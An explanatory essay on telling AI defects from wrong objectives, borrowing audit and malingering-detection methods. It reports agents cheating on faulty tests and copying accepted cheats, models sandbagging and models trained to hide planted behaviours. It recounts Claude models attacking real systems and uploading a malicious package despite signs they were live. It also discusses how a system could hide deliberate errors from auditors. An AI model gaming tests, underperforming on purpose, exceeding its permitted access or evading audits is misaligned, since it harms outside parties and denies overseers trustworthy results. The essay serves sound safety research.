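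Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, measured what four AI agents already believed instead of assigning them opinions. All four considered alcohol a more likely cause of throat cancer than COVID-19 vaccination. The agents then analysed artificial health records on 20,000 people. The data were the same each time except for the label on the exposure, which was alcohol, vaccination or just "X". The exposure was harmful in these records, but an agent could make the harm look smaller by wrongly adjusting for events after the exposure, such as follow-up visits.

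GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure was harmful in every run labelled alcohol, but in only 12% of those labelled vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the wrong adjustment for its preferred analysis in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccination runs.

An agent might have had some reason to treat the two exposures differently, so Yang built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same wrong adjustment made it look harmful. For two agents, the direction of the mistake reversed:

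| Share of runs that preferred the wrong adjustment | Harmful exposure: alcohol / vaccination | Harmless exposure: alcohol / vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often when it led to the conclusion they already found likely. A fixed belief about how to analyse alcohol data would not make their choice depend on the conclusion. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which means protecting a belief instead of testing it. But an agent that keeps checking surprising results and accepts expected ones would behave in much the same way, like the staff who check a low profit figure twice. The agents' beliefs probably come from their training data, and the belief about alcohol and throat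 cancer is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the wrong adjustment, so capable agents do not always show this bias.

Clearer instructions also helped. When Yang told GLM-5.2 exactly what effect to estimate and pointed out which measurements came after the exposure, it found harm in 46% of the vaccination runs instead of 12%.

If many agents err in the same direction, running more studies does not remove the bias. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) models each study's result as the sum of the true effect, a bias shared by all studies of that question, and an independent error. Only the independent errors average out. Human review has the same problem if agents trained on flawed human judgments make errors that people are also unlikely to catch, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues.

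### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pick up mistakes from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and would reject correct code. They could respond honestly, by reporting the fault or submitting correct code anyway, or dishonestly, by breaking the instructions and writing code specially to pass the faulty test.

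In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who saw in their team's shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of agents who had seen only honest work. Cheating also spread when an AI reviewer was added. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

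Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

All these cheats help the agents pass a test, so an auditor would see a completely one-sided pattern. But the agents may not have brought a fixed aim to the task, since most of them did not cheat when they worked alone. The models stayed the same throughout, so new training cannot explain the change. Vaid suggests that the agents treated acceptance as permission. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams who had an empty record and did not get that sentence. The record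 also showed agents a method that worked, which may be why they copied rejected cheats as well. Earlier training that rewarded passing tests probably plays a part, but the experiments did not test this. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The spread of cheating matters for anyone who counts mistakes, because it breaks the assumption that they are independent. If the average correlation between any two of *n* agents is *ρ*, then *n* agents give about as much information on how often agents cheat as

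*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, which is an illustrative figure, a network of 256 agents is worth about 19. The same formula limits the benefit of averaging. The variance of an average falls as 1/*E* only when the answers are independent, so 256 agents that read each other's work would reduce it about as much as 19 agents that work apart. An investigator who finds 100 identical cheats in such a network should look for the first one and count it, as with the invoices that all came from one outdated price list.

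## What further evidence could separate a wrong objective from a defect?

A one-sided pattern of mistakes can come from a single fault, an association learned in training or a goal, and an investigator cannot determine which by counting more mistakes. Auditors who find such a pattern look for a motive, an opportunity, concealment, implausible explanations and overridden controls. Under AS 2810, the PCAOB requires auditors to corroborate management's explanations of significant unusual transactions and amounts, and to do more work if an explanation is implausible, vague or inconsistent with other evidence. An unexpected relationship between figures is more worrying if it involves accounts that managers have a reason to manipulate, such as revenue.

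These signs have rough counterparts in AI systems:

| What auditors look for | Nearest counterpart in an AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The results that training or instructions reward | The system may have learned a different goal from the one its developers rewarded |
| Opportunity | Access to money, data or tools, with little checking | Harmless systems have the same access |
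| Concealment | Altered logs, or different answers when nobody seems to be reading | The system may produce a false account without any aim of hiding something |
| Implausible explanations | Written reasoning that conflicts with the evidence or with the system's actions | The reasoning may not describe what led to the action |
| Override of controls | Action against an explicit restriction | The system may have misread the restriction |

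Opportunity and override are the easiest auditing concepts to apply to AI systems, because logs can record both, but motive is harder. An auditor can read a sales director's bonus contract without looking at the accounts, and developers can similarly look up what they rewarded in training. Unlike the contract, which shows what the director stands to gain now, the training record shows only what shaped the system.

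Software is easier to investigate in one respect, because a developer can run the same system on the same invoice again and change one fact, such as the supplier, to see whether the system still approves it. An auditor cannot rerun a director's decision from last December in this way.

### Swapping the beneficiary

Suppose an AI system settles disputed invoices between firms, and its mistakes mostly favour a firm called Alder, which was the seller in nearly all of its disputes. An investigator takes 200 disputes between Alder and another firm, Birch, and swaps the two names, so that Alder becomes the buyer. The goods, prices and contract terms stay the same. An amount set too high benefits the seller, and one set too low benefits the buyer. The figures in this table are invented.

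| Average mistake in the amount | System with a defect | System that leans towards Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sells to Birch | +€40 (Alder gains) | +€40 (Alder gains) |
| Birch sells to Alder | +€40 (Alder loses) | −€40 (Alder gains) |

The two systems look identical until the investigator makes the swap. An error from a defect, such as a delivery charge that the program adds twice, keeps the same sign whoever is selling, but a bias towards Alder changes sign so that Alder still gains.

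Real results would probably be mixed. If the average mistakes in the two arrangements are *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, the part that stays with the task is (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>)/2, and the part that follows Alder is (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub>)/2. With averages of +€50 and −€10, the two parts are €20 and €30. If the mistakes vary independently with a standard deviation of €100, the part that follows Alder has a standard error of €5, so a value of €30 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

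The correct amount is the same in both arrangements, so it cancels when the investigator subtracts one result from the other. The swap test can therefore detect a bias toward one side even in disputes where nobody knows the right answer, which a count of mistakes cannot do. CrowdStrike's experiment with DeepSeek-R1 used the same logic, changing only the description of the customer.

If the lean follows Alder when the names are swapped, this shows that the system is sensitive to something about Alder. The cause may be an ordinary defect, such as a wrong discount in Alder's customer file, if the file moves with the name. The swap may also change the correct amount, if Alder is in a country with different tax rules.

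Training data can also cause a lean. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that only described it. Both kinds of data produced the behaviour. A model could pick up a preference for Alder in the same way from the past decisions of clerks who trusted the firm.

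A more demanding version of the test separates Alder's name from Alder's gain. In some disputes, the investigator could replace Alder with an unknown firm and mention elsewhere in the file that Alder owns it. In others, Alder's name would stay on the invoice, but the file would show that another company now receives the money. A system that habitually trusts the name should make mistakes mainly when Alder is named on the invoice, while one that works out who profits should make them mainly when Alder owns the unknown firm. Mistakes that follow Alder's profit would be better evidence of an objective, because the investigator could have predicted them from that objective.

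### Repairing the cause

Suppose the system overpays Alder by €12,000 a month through a duplicated delivery charge and by €1,000 through wrong interest calculations. If both faults are ordinary defects, repairing the delivery charge should reduce Alder's gain to about €1,000 a month. If the interest errors instead grow to €10,000 the next month, the system may be reaching the same result by another route, much as a finance department might find an offsetting entry soon after an auditor's correction.

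The growth could also be innocent, because one defect can hide another. A program that stops checking an invoice at the first discrepancy may never reach the faulty interest calculation until someone fixes the delivery charge. The investigator can test this by looking at the other firms. A newly exposed defect should produce wrong interest for all of them, whereas a system that aims to benefit Alder should overpay only Alder.

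The test is less conclusive for a trained model, because there may be no faulty line of code to replace. Developers usually have to retrain the model, which can unintentionally change other behaviour. If they also correct the reward that produced a misaligned objective, the objective may disappear along with the mistakes. Alder's gain would then fall to zero, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the system had only a defect.

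### Unrelated faults with one beneficiary

An investigator may also find several faults with separate root causes that all favour the same party. If there are *n* such faults, and each is equally likely to favour any of *k* firms, the probability that all of them favour the same firm is

*k* × (1/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 1/*k*<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

If four independent faults are each equally likely to favour either of two firms, the chance that all four favour the same one is one in eight. With ten firms, it is one in a thousand, so a shared beneficiary is much stronger evidence against unrelated defects when there are many firms.

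Firms are rarely equally exposed to faults, though. If Alder sends 60% of the invoices and nine other firms share the rest equally, the probability that all four faults favour one firm rises to about 13%. The remaining faults can also favour Alder if it complains about underpayments more than the other firms do, because the faults that hurt it are then repaired more often.

The calculation depends on the faults being unrelated. In a conventional program, the investigator can check whether different people wrote the faulty parts at different times. Even if they did, one dishonest employee may have altered all of them. A trained model has no such separate parts, and a single learned association with Alder could affect charges, interest and discounts. The investigator should also choose the possible beneficiaries before looking at the faults, because every firm belongs to many groups (small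 firms, local firms, exporters) and it is easy to find one afterwards that all the faults happen to favour.

### Scoring worse than a guess

When psychologists suspect that someone may be feigning memory loss or another impairment, often for money or to avoid punishment, they have a way to show that a person who gives wrong answers knows the right ones. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which a person sees 50 drawings and then has to pick each one out from a pair. Someone who remembered nothing and guessed would get about 25 right, and would get 15 or fewer only about 0.3% of the time. A person who scores 10 has almost certainly recognised many of the drawings and avoided them.

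*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who seemed to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly asked him which of two small sets of coins was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row, which someone guessing would do about once in a thousand attempts.

A score this low is strong evidence, but many people who feign an impairment never produce one. Laboratory studies find that such tests catch 40 to 60% of feigners and clear about 95% of genuine cases (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019, *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*). Psychologists therefore look for other evidence too. *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees* lists a widely used set of criteria for malingering, including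 a substantial outside incentive and the absence of a full psychiatric, neurological or developmental explanation. These two closely match an auditor's search for a motive and for innocent causes.

For software, a below-chance score rules out ignorance but not a defect. A program that calculates the right answer but reverses it because of a sign error would get every two-way question wrong. The investigator would have to test the program where a low score brings no advantage, because a sign error should reverse those answers too.

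### Models that underperform when told to

Researchers have applied this idea to "sandbagging", when an AI model deliberately underperforms on a test. Developers and regulators use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a hidden ability could be dangerous.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small language models to underperform on multiple-choice questions with ten options, where guessing gets 10% right. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and the lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%, still above chance. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, two of the models fell below chance, one of them to 2.4% in economics. These two models could avoid right answers, but a general instruction to underperform did not lead them to do so.

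When told to underperform, the third model, Llama-3-8B, chose the options labelled E or F for more than half of its answers, whatever they contained. On physics questions whose correct answer was E, it scored 33 percentage points higher when told to do badly.

Cacioli then moved the options for 2,000 questions to new positions, without changing their content, to check whether the model preferred those positions or the answers that happened to be there (*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, 2026). Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the move and 49.9% after it. It got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E, but only 4.3% when it was at A.

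Overall, the model's preference clearly stayed with the position, but the result for individual questions was less clear. The model kept the same letter on 37.3% of them, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position.

An investigator who did not know about the instruction would probably have called the preference for the letter E a defect, since it serves no obvious purpose. But the model was underperforming because somebody had told it to, so a pattern that looks mechanical can still have an aim behind it. These results come from small models given a very explicit instruction. A more capable model might avoid the correct answers themselves instead of favoring one letter.

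### Adding noise to a model

Another method tests directly for hidden ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This noise should lower the score of a model already performing at its full ability, but it may raise the score of an underperforming model by disrupting whatever suppresses the ability before damaging the ability itself.

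Tice and colleagues divided each model's best accuracy with noise by its accuracy without it. For normal models, this ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14, depending on the model and the test. For underperforming ones, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen in training. Mistral Large had a ratio of 1.5 when its instructions asked for maximum performance but a developer's note warned that a model that did too well would not be deployed. Without that incentive to do badly, its ratio was 1.1. Each of these two figures comes from a single measurement.

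The ratio can be high even when noise has not recovered an ability. Suppose a model avoids the right answer on questions with four options and scores 8%. Noise that turned its answers into random guesses would raise the score to 25%, for a ratio of about 3. Even for a normal model, the ratio tends to be slightly above 1 because it is calculated from the best of many noisy runs, another case of the optimizer's curse.

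The method worked much less well in a later study. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried adding noise to two larger models that they had trained to underperform. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were not, both within the range that Tice and colleagues had found for normal models. The earlier study had obtained ratios of 3 and 5 from two smaller models also trained to hide their ability, and it is unclear why the results differ.

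### Searching for planted behaviour

Before trying noise, Taylor and colleagues ran a more realistic exercise. One team of researchers trained five models, two that underperformed and three that were harmless, and another team had to identify which were underperforming. An earlier blind audit by Marks and co-authors (2025) had not included harmless models designed to mislead the investigators. Taylor and colleagues added them to see how often a suspicious investigator would wrongly accuse a model.

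After 160 hours, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one underperforming model and accused all three harmless ones, partly because the first team had given those models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the investigators got two out of five right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

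Training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not show which models had been underperforming. Developers may therefore be able to remove underperformance without finding out whether it was there.

In the same exercise, training one of the underperforming models, Cedar, on a science question improved its results on two unrelated tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed on only one kind of task, and training it on different tasks made almost no difference to its results on that kind. The repair test could therefore miss a model like Oak, because repairing one behaviour may change nothing elsewhere.

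*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool used a second AI model to write varied openings of texts for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Most tools for examining the models' internals helped less.

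Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from descriptions, but it gave only modest gains for those learned from demonstrations. These rates are probably too optimistic for a real investigation. Every model had something to find, so the investigator could not falsely accuse a harmless one. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, were closer to habits than to objectives, so an investigator who identified one correctly would still not know whether the model was pursuing a goal.

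### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, Anthropic, which develops them, had to decide whether to blame the models or a fault in its tests. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access.

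In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the cases as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. The models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated. In September, after Anthropic had found a fourth case, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models' behaviour had been misaligned. Anthropic added that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had said about their own beliefs.

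In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence the model had received separately to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but during the task it nearly always read it in a way that let it continue.

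The company also changed single facts in the incident records and let the models continue from there, which is close to the logic of the swap test. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real system and 88% with them. It went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays either way. If the model had simply misunderstood where it was, better information should have changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

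Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different facts. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

| What Anthropic added to the Opus 4.7 record | Replays in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A stronger prohibition from the operator | 0% |

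These figures include replays in which the model only read pages or data. They suggest its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, not on whether the company was real. It hardly ever checked the assumption on its own.

Another model, which Anthropic uses only for research, began attacking outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay soon after losing the target. Pressure to finish the task therefore seems to explain much of what it did.

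Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to conceal what they had done. It calls the problems "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In an auditor's terms, this is closer to management bias than to fraud, because the models' judgments favoured finishing the task and it remains unclear how far they were aware of this. The set-up was also faulty, which explains how the models reached outside systems but not why they carried on despite the evidence.

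The replays also show why persistence can mislead an investigator who relies on the repair test. When Anthropic simulated a safeguard that blocked harmful actions, Mythos 5 often tried something similar, whereas Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Mythos 5 was clearly pursuing a goal, but it was the one it had been given, which was to find a secret. If a system looks for another route after a repair, it has an aim, but the investigator still has to find out whether that aim is wrong.

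Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training. It found milder biased reasoning in about 2 to 4% of training episodes for recent models, but the rate did not rise as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded such reasoning directly. The assessment is also limited because Anthropic was examining its own products and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. The replays started partway through each incident, after the model had begun to act. Anthropic has asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate as well.

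One finding supports the auditors' rule about corroborating explanations. A monitoring system that read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions flagged about 1% of the actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the same system flagged about half.

### Hiding among honest mistakes

All of these tests assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A system that detected a test could make mistakes in both directions so that they seemed to balance, or make too few deliberate mistakes to stand out among the accidental ones.

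People already do the first of these. According to Orthey and colleagues, about 45 to 50% of people who feign an impairment mix right and wrong answers so that they appear to be guessing. The researchers had 73 people who used this strategy pretend to be red-green colour-blind. In the standard version of the test, the number of right answers did not distinguish them from simulated guessers.

But their answers differed from real guesses in other ways. People who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues also made the colours fainter on some questions, which should make no difference to someone who cannot tell them apart. For 28% of the feigners, the share of right answers depended significantly on colour strength, compared with 5% of the simulated guessers. Most feigners still escaped this check, and software may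 be better than people at producing random-looking answers.

If the system balanced its mistakes, giving back as many euros as it took, Alder would gain nothing. To benefit Alder while its mistakes still looked balanced, the system would have to favour Alder mainly in work that it did not expect anyone to check. Investigators can make this harder by sampling the system's ordinary work at random and comparing the results with those from tests it could recognise.

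A system can also look worse because it recognizes that it is being tested. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in a simulation, its newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do if they believed it was real.

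Honest errors can hide deliberate ones even if nobody balances anything. Fang and two co-authors, who found this camouflage effect in company accounts, explain it with a model of a manager who can add a bias *b* to reported earnings. The manager gains from a higher share price but runs risks, such as lawsuits, whose cost is (*c*/2)*b*². The most profitable bias is

*b* = *xβ* / *c*,

where *x* is how much the manager gains from a higher share price and *β* is how strongly the price responds to reported earnings.

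Frequent honest errors make manipulation harder to detect, which lowers *c* and raises the bias. They also make investors trust reported earnings less, which lowers *β* and reduces the bias. To use invented numbers, if errors halve *c* and reduce *β* by a quarter, the bias grows by 50%, but if they reduce *c* by 10% and *β* by 30%, it shrinks by 22%.

The data fit this account. Companies' tendency to misstate on purpose first rises with their industry's rate of honest errors, then falls when that rate is high. According to HKUST, a co-author's university, the camouflage effect was the stronger one for most of the companies.

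The part about detection applies to AI systems whether or not they respond to incentives as managers do. In the earlier invoice example, random mistakes have a standard deviation of €10 and lean in one direction by an average of 50 cents. It takes about (2 × 10/0.5)², or 1,600, independent cases for that lean to be two standard errors from zero. If developers fix enough ordinary defects to halve the standard deviation, it takes about 400.
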